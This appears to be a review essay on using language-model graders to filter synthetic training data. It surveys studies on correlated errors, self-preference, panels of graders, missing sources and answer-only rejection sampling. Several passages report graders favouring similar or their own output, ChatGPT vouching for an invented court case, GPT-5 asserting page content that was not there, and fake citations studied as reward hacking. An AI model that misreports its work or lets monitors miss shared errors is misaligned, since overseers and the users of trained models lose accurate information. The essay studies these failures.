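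Kim and colleagues also found that, on the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement on errors, and sharing a base architecture with 7.6 points more. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, especially when both models in the pair were accurate, and this held after controlling for developer and, where known, architecture and size. On the smaller leaderboard, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

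Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion about accuracy with a different measure. Two very accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models choose the same option, and c_exp is the probability that two independent models with the same accuracies would do so. A κ of 0 means the models are no more similar than their accuracies imply. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same band from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions than on easy ones, so question difficulty explains little of the trend.

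Both studies used multiple-choice tests and models from early 2025 or before. They give good reason to expect substantial overlap in errors between any two strong models, but we can't determine ρ for a particular generator and grader in 2026 from them.

### Graders score similar models higher

Goel and colleagues then tested how a model's similarity to its grader affects grading. They took 8,707 difficult questions that make sense with or without answer options and had 39 models answer each one in both forms. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine graders. The graders then marked the free-text answers as correct or incorrect, with no reference answer.

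Goel and colleagues found that all nine graders gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Part of this is legitimate, because a model similar to a good grader is likely to be good too. After controlling for accuracy, they still found a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 between similarity and marks, generally weaker for the larger graders. They could not make a model less similar to a grader without also changing its abilities, so the result is an association and doesn't establish that similarity caused the higher marks.

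In one of their examples, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of the answers from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the grader ranked the two in the wrong order. If 41% of the smaller model's free-text answers were right, the grader must have accepted at least 30 of every 59 wrong answers to reach 71%, even if it accepted every correct one. That puts e above 50%. The real figure is probably higher, because questions are easier with options to choose from.

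Kim and colleagues ran a simpler version, in which the grader's own multiple-choice answers served as the answer key. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The overrating was often largest for models from the grader's own developer. Each grader also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked correct answers as wrong on questions it had missed. In a filter, the overrating would cause false acceptances and the underrating would cause false rejections. A weak grader paired with a strong generator would discard the answers that only the generator got right, which are some of the most worth keeping.

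The extreme case is a model grading its own output, as gpt-oss-120b did for LLM-jp-4. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. This is only indirect evidence about factual errors, because it concerns the quality of research work rather than the truth of single statements, but it does show that the preference persists in the strongest current models.

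A model can sometimes grade its own answers well. GPT-4o did so on Korean fire-safety law, probably because it could compare its answers with the official replies. Overlap between the generator's and the grader's errors does the most damage when the grader can rely only on its own training. Even a knowledgeable grader has a related problem without the source document, which may contain facts that no model has learned.

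### Two models judging the same claims

Gorbett and colleagues measured shared error most directly. They asked 15 models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, to judge whether the same claims were true. The claims came from five datasets: short statements of single facts, answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions, yes-or-no questions about a passage, inferences from one sentence to another, and statements about whether a film review was positive.

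The researchers measured each model's opinion of a claim in two ways. They recorded the probability it gave to "Yes" in its text output, and they trained a linear probe on labelled claims. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a claim is true. The probes show what happens to shared error when each judge becomes more accurate.

With text outputs, pairs of models both accepted 30.2% of the false claims. Much of this overlap came from a tendency to answer "Yes" to nearly everything. When Gorbett and colleagues adjusted each model's threshold so that it answered "Yes" as often as its probe did, the overlap fell to 13.3%. Chance accounted for 9.3 points of the remaining overlap and correlation for the other 4.0. The average correlation between errors was 0.25, close to the 0.3 in the worked example.

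The rate varied widely with the kind of claim. On questions that invite misconceptions, pairs of models accepted 21% of the false answers even after the adjustment. Shared errors were rare on short statements such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia".

A developer sees only the claims that both models accept, so the share of those claims that are false is the more practical figure. Gorbett and colleagues measured it on pairs of opposite claims, one true and one false. When both models accepted the same claim, it was false in 8% to 37% of cases for text outputs on three of the datasets, and in under 3% for the short factual statements (each figure is the median across pairs of models). Half of the claims in this test were false by design, and a decent generator is wrong much less often than that, so the 37% is not a forecast for a training set. The models also answered immediately, with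 any step-by-step reasoning switched off.

Many developers choose a grader from a different family than the generator, hoping it will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with the probes. When the two models came from different families, the average correlation between their errors was 0.26 instead of 0.36, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

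This is partly because two of the five families contained only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average. They appeared only in cross-family pairs and made those pairs look worse. Leaving them out removed the difference in accuracy, but the benefit of crossing families was still at most about one point. According to the formula, correlation produced only about half of the shared errors in these pairs, so reducing it by a quarter or less could not remove many of them. The overlap in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer will learn far more by measuring it for a few candidate graders than by choosing a grader by brand.

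### Proving shared errors without labels

Measuring how much the generator's and grader's errors overlap normally requires knowing which claims are false, and a developer with millions of new examples doesn't know that. Gorbett and colleagues devised a test that can prove some errors are shared without using any labels.

The test uses complement pairs, each made of two claims of which exactly one is true. "The Aldermere Bridge opened before 1930" and "The Aldermere Bridge opened in 1930 or later" are such a pair. The developer asks each model about each claim separately. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If both models do this, they share an error, because both have accepted the false claim, whichever it is. The shared error rate is at least the share of pairs on which this happens.

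Suppose both models accept "before 1930" and reject "in 1930 or later". Both are wrong, but neither has contradicted itself, so their verdicts alone look the same as those of two models that are both right. Gorbett and colleagues call this kind of error a flip. In their illustration, two models share 10 errors in 100 pairs. Both models accept both claims in 6 of these, so the test proves those 6 errors and misses the other 4.

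They also prove that no other way of using the same verdicts could do better without further assumptions. When both models accept one claim in a pair and reject the other, their verdicts are the same whether they are both right or both wrong, so the verdicts can't be used to tell a correct agreement from a shared error. The only guaranteed upper limit on the rate of shared errors is the models' overall rate of agreement, which was far too high to be useful.

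How much the test catches depends on how the models fail. With raw text outputs, it caught 71% to 98% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset, largely because models that say yes to everything constantly contradict themselves. After the adjustment for that habit, it caught 30% to 78%. With probes, which had learned from both claims of each pair and so tended to answer consistently, it caught 5% to 77%. The 5% came from one type of probe on the yes-or-no questions about a passage, where 73% of the shared errors were flips by both models.

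The test is therefore least informative about strong graders, which are the ones developers most want to use. A strong grader rarely contradicts itself, so its proven minimum overlap with the generator will be close to zero whether the true overlap is large or small. A developer could run the test on a whole dataset and discard every example that produced a contradiction, but the errors that the grader judges consistently would remain. The guarantee also fails if a model writes the opposite claims and some of the resulting pairs contain two true claims or two false ones.

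The probes' confidence can help people find some of the errors that the test misses. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that two probes both accepted and ranked them by how close the less certain probe was to rejecting each one. Among the least certain tenth, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the claims that both probes accepted. People who check that tenth first would find errors at more than twice the rate of a random check, although most of the shared errors would be in the other nine-tenths.

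### A more accurate grader

The obvious remedy is a more accurate grader. Under the formula, halving the grader's error rate reduces the share of errors that pass at any fixed correlation. Replacing text outputs with the more accurate probes cut the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. Nearly all of this gain came from accuracy, because chance overlap fell from 9.3 to 5.4 points while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0 to 3.7. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector specifically to find shared errors among claims the two models agreed on, but a probe trained only to distinguish true claims from false ones found them better.

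The main objection is that accuracy and correlation tend to rise together, as both leaderboard studies found. In the table above, cutting the grader's error rate from 10% to 5% brings no benefit if the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Neither study reports ρ for generators and graders, so they can't show whether real upgrades raise it that much.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that graders with very different designs can make the same errors. They compared ordinary language-model graders with two "decision models", which choose among permitted answers and return probabilities without writing any text. They took the 84 errors about which one decision model, Jev, was most confident, and gave the same items to three inexpensive language-model graders from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. These graders repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of cases,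 compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. The more expensive models from the same three companies repeated it in 95%.

Better graders did catch somewhat more of the confident errors made by the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider. The inexpensive graders repeated 86.5% of those errors, and the expensive ones repeated about 80%. If errors were independent, the rate would be a little under half.

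These figures need a large qualification, because the items were ratings of essays, dialogues and chatbot replies, and an "error" was a departure from the average human rating. On the sets with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed, so some of what looks like shared error may be a shared reading of a vague rubric. A factual item, such as a date in a town's records, leaves less room for interpretation. Still, the study makes it hard to assume that a grader of a different design, or from a higher price tier, will be wrong on different items.

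### A panel of graders

A second grader may catch an error that the first one misses. If nine independent graders were each right about two thirds of the time, their majority vote would be right far more often than any one of them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how close real panels come to that ideal. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

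Kohli summarised the result as an effective number of votes, with a formula from survey statistics:

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of graders and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine graders and a correlation of 0.391, n is 9/4.128, or about 2.2. The panel held roughly as much information as two independent graders. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here, so no number of additional graders with the same correlation could add up to three independent votes.

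The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single grader on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent graders with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two further sets of inference questions, the best single grader beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes by each grader's accuracy barely helped. Asking the graders to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

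Graders from different families shared errors almost as much as graders from the same family, with average error correlations of about 0.39 and 0.44. The three most correlated pairs all paired models from different families, and the highest correlation (0.60) was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of the best model from each of the seven families was equivalent to 1.9 independent graders.

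The ambiguity of many such sentences doesn't seem to explain the low effective number of votes. A majority of 100 people may be a questionable standard of truth, and Kohli chose a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of votes was still only 2.7. Simulated panels of people, drawn from the same pool of human labels, had an effective size of 4.0 to 5.8 across the three sets.

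Unlike an evaluation, a filter can also discard every example on which the graders disagree. In Kohli's data, all nine graders gave the same label on 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong, compared with 28% for the majority vote on all items. Keeping only the unanimous items discards more than two thirds of the data. If the graders' errors were independent, the error rate on those items would be about 0.02%, so the number of graders who agree is a poor guide to how likely they are to be right.

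Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar limit with many more models. The 67 models tested came from 21 providers and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote among their answers could be right on more than 94.8% of the problems. The correlations between pairs of models would have predicted that every model fails on only about 2.3% of problems, so measuring graders two at a time can understate how often a whole panel fails together.

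The 67 models may all have failed without sharing an error, because their wrong answers may have differed. If they did, a rule requiring unanimity would have rejected them. Some of the 17 stored answers may also be wrong, which would make every model appear to fail. Chen's results partly support panels, because among groups of similar quality, a mixture of models with less correlated errors beat repeated answers from one model.

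In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026) built a training set by having a Qwen3 model write claims from economic statistics and two graders compare each claim with the data behind it. One grader was the same Qwen3 model. The other was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which they added because models tend to favour output from their own family. They kept only the claims that both graders marked true.

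Qwen3 accepted about 92,800 of some 103,900 claims. Llama, a grader from another model family, then removed 5,274 of these, or 5.7%. It labeled only 579 of them false and the other 4,695 as having too little information to judge. Native speakers reviewed a sample of the claims that had passed both graders and rated 13% of the 143 English ones "bad" (the 95% interval is about 9% to 20%). "Bad" covered poor wording as well as false statements, so 13% is not a residual error rate. But it is more than twice the share that Llama removed, and both graders had access to the source data.

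### A grader checked by another model

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a pipeline that teaches AI agents to delegate work and to give each helper agent access only to the files and tools it needs. GLM-5.2, an open model from China, is the default model throughout. It wrote the tasks, carried them out and graded the resulting records. When grading, it did not see the step-by-step plan that had guided the work. It kept 2,871 of 4,413 records, or 65%. Developers sometimes use a second model to validate the grader.

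To validate the grader, the developers randomly sampled 100 records from the unfiltered data and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol grade them by the same criteria. The two models agreed on 91. *From Procedures to Permissions* accurately describes this as a measure of how sensitive the filter is to the choice of grader, but also cites it as support for using a language model as the filter, which is a stronger claim.

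Two graders that each accepted 65% of records at random would agree on 54.5% of them. The models agreed on 91%, so they were responding to something in the records. But like the rate of agreement with people, this figure doesn't distinguish false acceptances from false rejections. Even if GPT-6 Sol is always right, the residual error rate could be from zero to 14% (9 of about 65 accepted records), depending on how many of the nine disagreements were false acceptances.

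If GPT-6 Sol can also be wrong, even the 14% is not an upper limit. An error that both models accept counts as agreement, so it raises the 91% agreement rate. Two graders with more correlated errors would have agreed more often on equally bad data.

The records the filter discarded were evidently worse than the ones it kept. When the developers replaced the filtered records with randomly chosen ones, the trained model's rate of completed tasks fell from 56.6% to 49.2%, and its overall score for managing helpers fell from 44.6 to 32.8, close to the untrained model's 30.8. This comparison can't measure how many of the kept records are wrong, because nobody had removed the errors that the generator and grader share from either model's training data.

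People could have measured those errors by checking the records both models accepted. That would be about 60 of the 100 if GPT-6 Sol was as lenient as GLM-5.2. If people found no mistakes in 60, that would put the error rate among such records below about 5%.

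## Errors a grader cannot see without the source

A grader can pass a wrong answer even when it doesn't share the generator's mistake. Suppose an answer says "The Aldermere Bridge opened in 1928," when the bridge opened in 1931, and the grader's training text never mentioned the bridge. The sentence is fluent, the date is plausible, and the grader has no other date to compare it with. If the answer adds that the bridge had its tenth anniversary in 1938, a search for internal contradictions won't find the error either.

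An answer-only grader would return the same verdict, apart from random variation, whether the town's records gave the opening date as 1928 or 1931, because the question and answer are the same text in both cases. That verdict would be wrong in one of them. Only a grader that also receives the records can tell the two cases apart.

A developer might catch a shared error by finding a grader that learned the right date. But when an error can be detected only from the source, a different grader, or even a panel of nine, doesn't help if none of them saw the records. In practice, the two kinds of error are hard to separate, because a grader's memory can partly substitute for the source. Memory works well for the opening date of the Golden Gate Bridge but badly for Aldermere's.

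### The same graders with and without the source

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested how much the missing source matters by giving the same graders the same prompts with and without it. In one example, taken from a public collection of answers whose errors human annotators had marked, someone asked the average price of adding a storey to a house. The system found three relevant passages but replied that it couldn't work out a cost from them.

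A grader that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. The answer declines to guess, which would be right if the information were missing, but one of the passages gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, and possibly as much as $500. The grader pointed this out when it also received the passages.

In their main comparison, Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as graders on 1,100 claims from eleven datasets. People had labelled whether a source document supported each claim. The graders were scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims a grader passes and the share of unsupported claims it flags. In the notation used for filters, this is (t + 1 − e)/2, and chance is 0.5. The three graders scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with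 it.

Using a more expensive grader didn't make up for the missing source document. Opus 4.8's list prices were 10 to 17 times those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the best score without the document was still far below the worst score with it.

The document also reduced the share of supported claims that were wrongly flagged from 43% to 15%, so t rose from 57% to 85%. Combined with the balanced accuracies, this implies that e fell from about 42% to about 28%. If 20% of a developer's candidates were wrong, a filter with the first pair of rates would leave about 16% of the training file wrong, and one with the second pair about 8%. So the source roughly halves the residual error rate, but it doesn't come close to eliminating it. (An unsupported claim can still be true, so these figures measure agreement with the source.)

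A grader without the source can be too strict rather than too lenient. On sentences from news summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash without the article flagged 93% of the wrong sentences and 80% of the correct ones, so filtering on its flags would have discarded most of the good sentences along with the errors. With the article, it flagged 31% of the correct sentences and caught slightly fewer errors. The setup probably contributed to the strictness, since the prompt listed types of defect to look for and a sentence counted as flagged if the model flagged it in any of three runs. A prompt that asks for a score from 1 to 5 may well make the grader too lenient.

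The study has several weaknesses. Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions before the experiments and tested 81 of them. Only 32 met the thresholds they had set, although 50 went in the predicted direction, and most of the numerical predictions they drew from their theory failed. They recorded the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm the timing. Some results also depend on using a small language model to match graders' complaints to marked errors. On one set of answers, access to the source raised the share of errors found by 26 percentage points under a generous matching rule but lowered it by 3 under a strict one. The comparison on 1,100 claims is the most reliable evidence because it needs no such matching.

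Supplying the source did not always help. On summaries of long documents, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.689 to 0.700, apparently because the grader couldn't make use of so much text. On translations out of English in two language pairs, the source made the grader 7 to 11 points worse. The three graders were also fairly similar in ability, so the results don't show how a much stronger grader would do without the source.

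### Outdated facts

The house-extension answer contradicts a source that the grader didn't see. For errors of this kind, the e of about 42% is a rough estimate of how often they survive grading. Researchers have also measured how often outdated citations and obscure numbers get past a grader. There is much less evidence on dropped qualifications and invented citations.

An outdated answer can pass grading because it matches a source that was once correct. In 2001 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued RFC 2821, a standard for sending email. RFC 5321 replaced it in 2008. An answer that cites RFC 2821 as the current standard may quote it perfectly, and a grader that checks the answer against RFC 2821 will find that they agree.

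Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, built a test from 48 standards that had since been replaced by newer ones. Each grader received a question, an answer citing the old standard, and the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards. The researchers removed any sentence in the abstracts that announced the replacement. In some conditions, the grader also received a line from a record of which standards were still in force. When the record was correct, the graders caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, as a simple lookup would.

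The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The graders caught the following numbers of those 24:

| Grader | Documents only | With the faulty record | With the faulty record and a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
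| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Gemini and Claude caught the RFC 2821 error from the documents but missed it when the record listed that standard as in force. Across all four graders, the faulty record led to 77 misses, and in 75 of them the grader raised no complaint about the answer. Graders also caught fewer errors when the record stated only that no replacement was recorded, which was true. The warning restored most of the lost catches for three graders, but it also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer document had amended but not replaced.

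A developer who supplies an incomplete source can therefore end up with a worse filter than one who supplies only the documents. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because most replacements had nearly the same title as the standard they replaced. From the documents alone, Claude caught 7 of the 15 pairs with different titles, and Gemma caught 2. Contracts and regulations may look even less like the texts that amend them.

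In most pipelines the grader wouldn't have the newer document. In a pilot, Shah and colleagues gave Gemini only the citation. It flagged problems in all 24 outdated answers but identified the real fault in only 11. A filter might still have discarded the other 13, but a grader that flags answers for the wrong reasons may flag good ones too.

### Obscure numbers and names

Some facts are too obscure for a grader to remember and too scattered for a few passages to contain. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, studied questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of cells made in a certain way. They calculated the correct answers to 755 questions from 45,441 records of real devices. Six systems built on the model Qwen3-14B produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. Some of the wrong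 answers gave a mean where the question asked for a median, or mixed lead-free tin cells with tin-lead alloys, and neither mistake can be detected from the number alone.

Three graders judged the answers under three conditions. They accepted these shares of the wrong ones:

| Grader | Answer only | With retrieved material | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 0.1% |
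| Qwen3-14B | 45.7% | 30.1% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.0% | 25.6% | 17.0% |

A stronger grader helped a great deal here, unlike in the comparison by Kumar and colleagues. Opus 5.5 accepted only 11.1% of the wrong answers, but four fifths of the candidates were wrong, and it also rejected 30.7% of the correct answers. As a result, about 38% of a training file built from the answers it accepted would have been wrong.

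Giving Opus 5.5 the retrieved material would have reduced the share of the file that was wrong only to about 34%. For most systems, that material consisted of up to eight passages from the literature, which can't confirm a median calculated from hundreds of devices. A source helps only if it contains the evidence needed to check the particular claim. Given the correct answer, Opus 5.5 would have left about 0.4% of the file wrong.

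The wrong answers that were hardest to detect came from the most accurate system, which could query the database of devices. Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6% of this system's wrong answers when it saw the answer alone. When Han and colleagues also showed it the database queries and their results, it found some of the faulty calculations but still accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers.

None of these studies measured errors in obscure names separately. A grader would presumably miss a wrong name for the engineer of the Aldermere Bridge as easily as a wrong date, but that is a guess.

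### Dropped qualifications

A generated claim can also go further than its source. One historical text says that men "may have been" more susceptible to a plague, and an answer citing it drops the "may". Another source says that each Ebola patient typically infects 1.5 to 2.0 people, and the answer gives the number as 2.0. Both examples come from *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, for which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 198 pairs of claims. In each pair, the cited passage supported one claim, and the other claim overstated the passage.

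Four graders, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored both claims with access to the passage. When asked only whether the passage supported the claim, they scored the overstated version at least as high as the accurate one in 47.2% of comparisons. Asking them explicitly about the strength of the claim reduced this to 24.5%, and this worked just as well when the prompt didn't name the kinds of overstatement in the test.

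These percentages show that a grader can have the right source and still overlook the difference between "may" and "did". That difference matters in a training file because the student learns the stronger claim. The percentages aren't survival rates, because the researchers chose passages in which overstatement was easy to produce, and a tie counts as a failure even if the grader rejected both claims.

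### Invented and misplaced citations

In 2023, a lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in a New York federal court, submitted a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, and it said yes. The name, court and reference number all had the usual form, so only a search of court records could expose the error.

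Even a search can be inconclusive, because a real work may be missing from the databases. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes an automatic citation checker that agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. It couldn't distinguish nonexistent works from real ones that its databases don't cover. The researchers therefore used a language model with web search to recheck 31,980 citations that the checker had called fabricated or unverifiable. They didn't recheck the citations that the checker had accepted as real, and they report that this shortcut failed on their data. They also didn't measure how often an ordinary grader accepts an invented citation.

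A citation can also be real but point to the wrong page. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), researchers changed the page numbers of legal citations and gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the text of the wrong page. In one case, about a casino company's bonds, they replaced page 364 with page 371, which described competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page contained a statement about judging misrepresentations in context, but no such statement appears there. In roughly two thirds of the altered citations it accepted, GPT-5 wrote that the page expressly contained words that were not on it.

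### Audits of self-instruct data

Self-instruct is especially prone to errors of this kind because the generator makes up the question and writes the answer from memory, so there is often no source to give the grader. In the original work, Wang and colleagues had 200 randomly chosen instructions reviewed, with one instance of each. The instruction, input and output were all correct in 54% of cases. *MUFFIN* (2023) quotes this figure for comparison with 72.5% for its own data. No AI grader had screened the original examples, so 54% is the rate for a generator of that time before any AI grading.

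The other 46% isn't a rate of factual errors either. The reviewer judged whether each output was "a correct and acceptable response", and an example could also fail because its input didn't suit the instruction. Wang and colleagues argued that most of the faulty examples were still in the right format or partly correct, and so could teach a model to follow instructions.

Other early projects took the same view of the data's purpose. *Rapidly Developing High-quality Instruction Data and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a manual check of 100 Japanese self-instruct examples for format and fluency. The check excluded factual accuracy on the ground that instruction data exists to teach a model to follow instructions, "not to provide it with exact factual information". Excluding accuracy would be reasonable if training on an answer taught only its format.

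An early audit in *DoG-Instruct* (2023) counted factual errors separately. Annotators used search engines to check 50 examples from each of several datasets. They found more factual errors in Alpaca-GPT-4 and Evol-Instruct, two datasets written from scratch by models, than in datasets built from human-written documents. Fifty examples give only a rough estimate for each dataset, but the difference is plausible because a model working from a document has less to recall.

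AI grading of self-instruct data became popular in 2023. Stanford researchers had used self-instruct to produce Alpaca, 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. In *AlpaGasus*, Lichang Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT score every example from 0 to 5 and kept the roughly 9,000 that scored at least 4.5. A model trained on this subset did better in their tests than one trained on all of Alpaca. ChatGPT saw the instruction, the input and the response, but no source. The result therefore shows that the filter selected more useful examples, but it does not show that the filter removed the false ones.

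Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, went back to Alpaca and four other instruction datasets. GPT-4o-mini rated each example for rarity, complexity and informativeness, a list that doesn't include accuracy. It then combined low-scoring examples into 54,888 new ones. The researchers compared 30 of these, chosen at random, with the original examples:

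| Criterion | Passed |
|---|---|
| Clear question | 28 of 30 (93%) |
| Complete context | 28 of 30 (93%) |
| Information from the originals properly combined | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Faithful and consistent answer | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| All criteria | 14 of 30 (47%) |

GPT-4o-mini had screened these examples, but not strictly. It checked each candidate for key terms, a well-formed question, enough context and a direct answer, then checked whether the final answer addressed the question without irrelevant material. If a candidate failed, the pipeline repaired it and checked it again, up to three versions at each stage. If no version met every condition, the pipeline kept the one with the fewest failures. So the 40% of answers that were unfaithful is not the error rate that would remain after a filter that rejects every failure.

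The examples did best on the clarity of the question and the completeness of the context, which are the criteria the checks covered. As Yang and colleagues describe the method, the final check takes the new example as input but not the originals, so it had little chance of catching an answer that departed from them. With only 30 examples, the 95% interval for the share of faithful answers runs from about 42% to 75%, but even the top of that range is well below the 93% for clear questions.

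Models trained on the reconstructed data still scored higher on average than models trained on the low-scoring originals. Benchmark scores can therefore improve even when many answers in the training data disagree with their sources.

### Source-grounded grading and its cost

Source-grounded grading, in which the grader sees the source, is easiest when the generator worked from a document, because the pipeline already has the text and only needs to pass it to the grader.

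A grader may not need the whole source. In one experiment on 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues gave the grader only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. It found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source. The short version missed the target they had set, because false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per correct answer. In a training pipeline, those false alarms would cause good examples to be thrown out. Requiring the grader to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint reduced false alarms to 2.88, with almost no drop in errors found.

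Giving the grader the wrong source does more harm than giving it too much text. Mixing the right source with ten irrelevant documents reduced the errors the grader found by only 2 to 5 points. Replacing the right source with one for a different question raised false alarms from 7.5 to 20.9 per correct answer, compared with 12.4 when the grader had no source.

A reference answer can replace the source when a question has only one right answer. On such questions, graders reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919 with the reference answer and 0.852 with the supporting text. On news summaries, which can be written in many acceptable ways, the grader did no better with a reference summary than with no source. Giving the grader both the article and the reference summary, rather than the article alone, lowered the score from 0.769 to 0.618, because the grader flagged true sentences that the reference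 left out.

Reference answers can also be incomplete or out of date. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, examined short answers to general-knowledge questions, each with a list of accepted answers. They estimate that about 30% of the answers marked wrong under those lists were factually correct. Their grader accepts answers that match the list and judges the others using a short note based on Wikipedia. A model writes the note from the question alone, so a wrong answer can't bias the search towards passages that seem to support it.

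The extra evidence mainly helped the grader recognize correct answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, correct answers fell short of full marks by an average of 0.082, compared with 0.198 for a grader that saw only the accepted answers and gave a yes-or-no verdict. But the average score for wrong answers rose from 0.027 to 0.073. That is a poor trade for a developer who wants a clean training file, unless the additional correct answers are especially valuable. Feng and colleagues say simple matching is hard to beat when the list of accepted answers is complete and current.

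Their grader cost about $0.0034 per answer with two runs, compared with $0.0008 for a grader that used only the accepted answers. Grading a million training examples would cost about $3,400 instead of $800, which is small beside the cost of training a large model. Finding the right evidence is the harder problem. Wikipedia has no page on the Aldermere Bridge, so the note would be empty and the grader would rely on what it learned in training.

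## Rejection sampling: right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Rejection sampling avoids the problem of missing evidence by using only questions with a stored answer, but that answer covers only a solution's conclusion. Suppose the question is "How many years did it take to build the Aldermere Bridge?" The stored answer is three, because work began in 1928 and the bridge opened in 1931. A generator writes, "Work began in 1925 and the bridge opened in 1928, so it took three years." Both dates are wrong, but the filter keeps the solution because the final answer matches.

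Fine-tuning then uses the whole solution, so it makes "1925" and "1928" more probable as well as "three", even though the filter checked only "three".

Developers often take an answer that matches the reference as evidence that the reasoning is sound. In *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026) note that most methods for training on model-written reasoning make this assumption. In *Aryabhata*, Rastogi, Dharashivkar and Varma (2025) built a model for India's engineering entrance exam. They sampled four solutions to each of about 130,000 questions, kept those whose answers matched the reference, and wrote that this filtering "ensures logical correctness". The filtering can't ensure this because it compares only the answers and doesn't check the steps.

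### Three ways past an answer check

A lucky guess reaches the stored answer through steps that don't support it. The errors may cancel, as the bridge dates do, or the model may have memorized the answer. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme example. The problem is to find 1/b, where b is the decimal part of √2, and the stored answer is √2 + 1, or about 2.414. In one accepted solution, the model calculated 1/b as 2.42, produced strings of unrelated words, suggested 8/3, and ended with 2.414.

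Fitted reasoning arises when the prompt gives the generator the stored answer and asks for steps that lead to it. *STaR* did this with its hints, and *MatVerse* did it for questions that had an answer but no worked solution. A matching answer is then almost no evidence that the reasoning is sound, because a generator that can't solve the problem can still copy the answer.

If the reference answer is wrong, the filter discards correct solutions and keeps any that reach the same false conclusion. This is worse than keeping a lucky guess, which at least ends with a true statement.

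### Why more attempts can make things worse

Suppose an answer check passes every correct solution and 10% of the wrong ones. If half of the attempts at a question are correct, 9% of the accepted solutions are wrong. If only 5% of the attempts are correct, 66% of the accepted solutions are wrong, because out of 1,000 attempts the check passes 50 correct solutions and 95 wrong ones.

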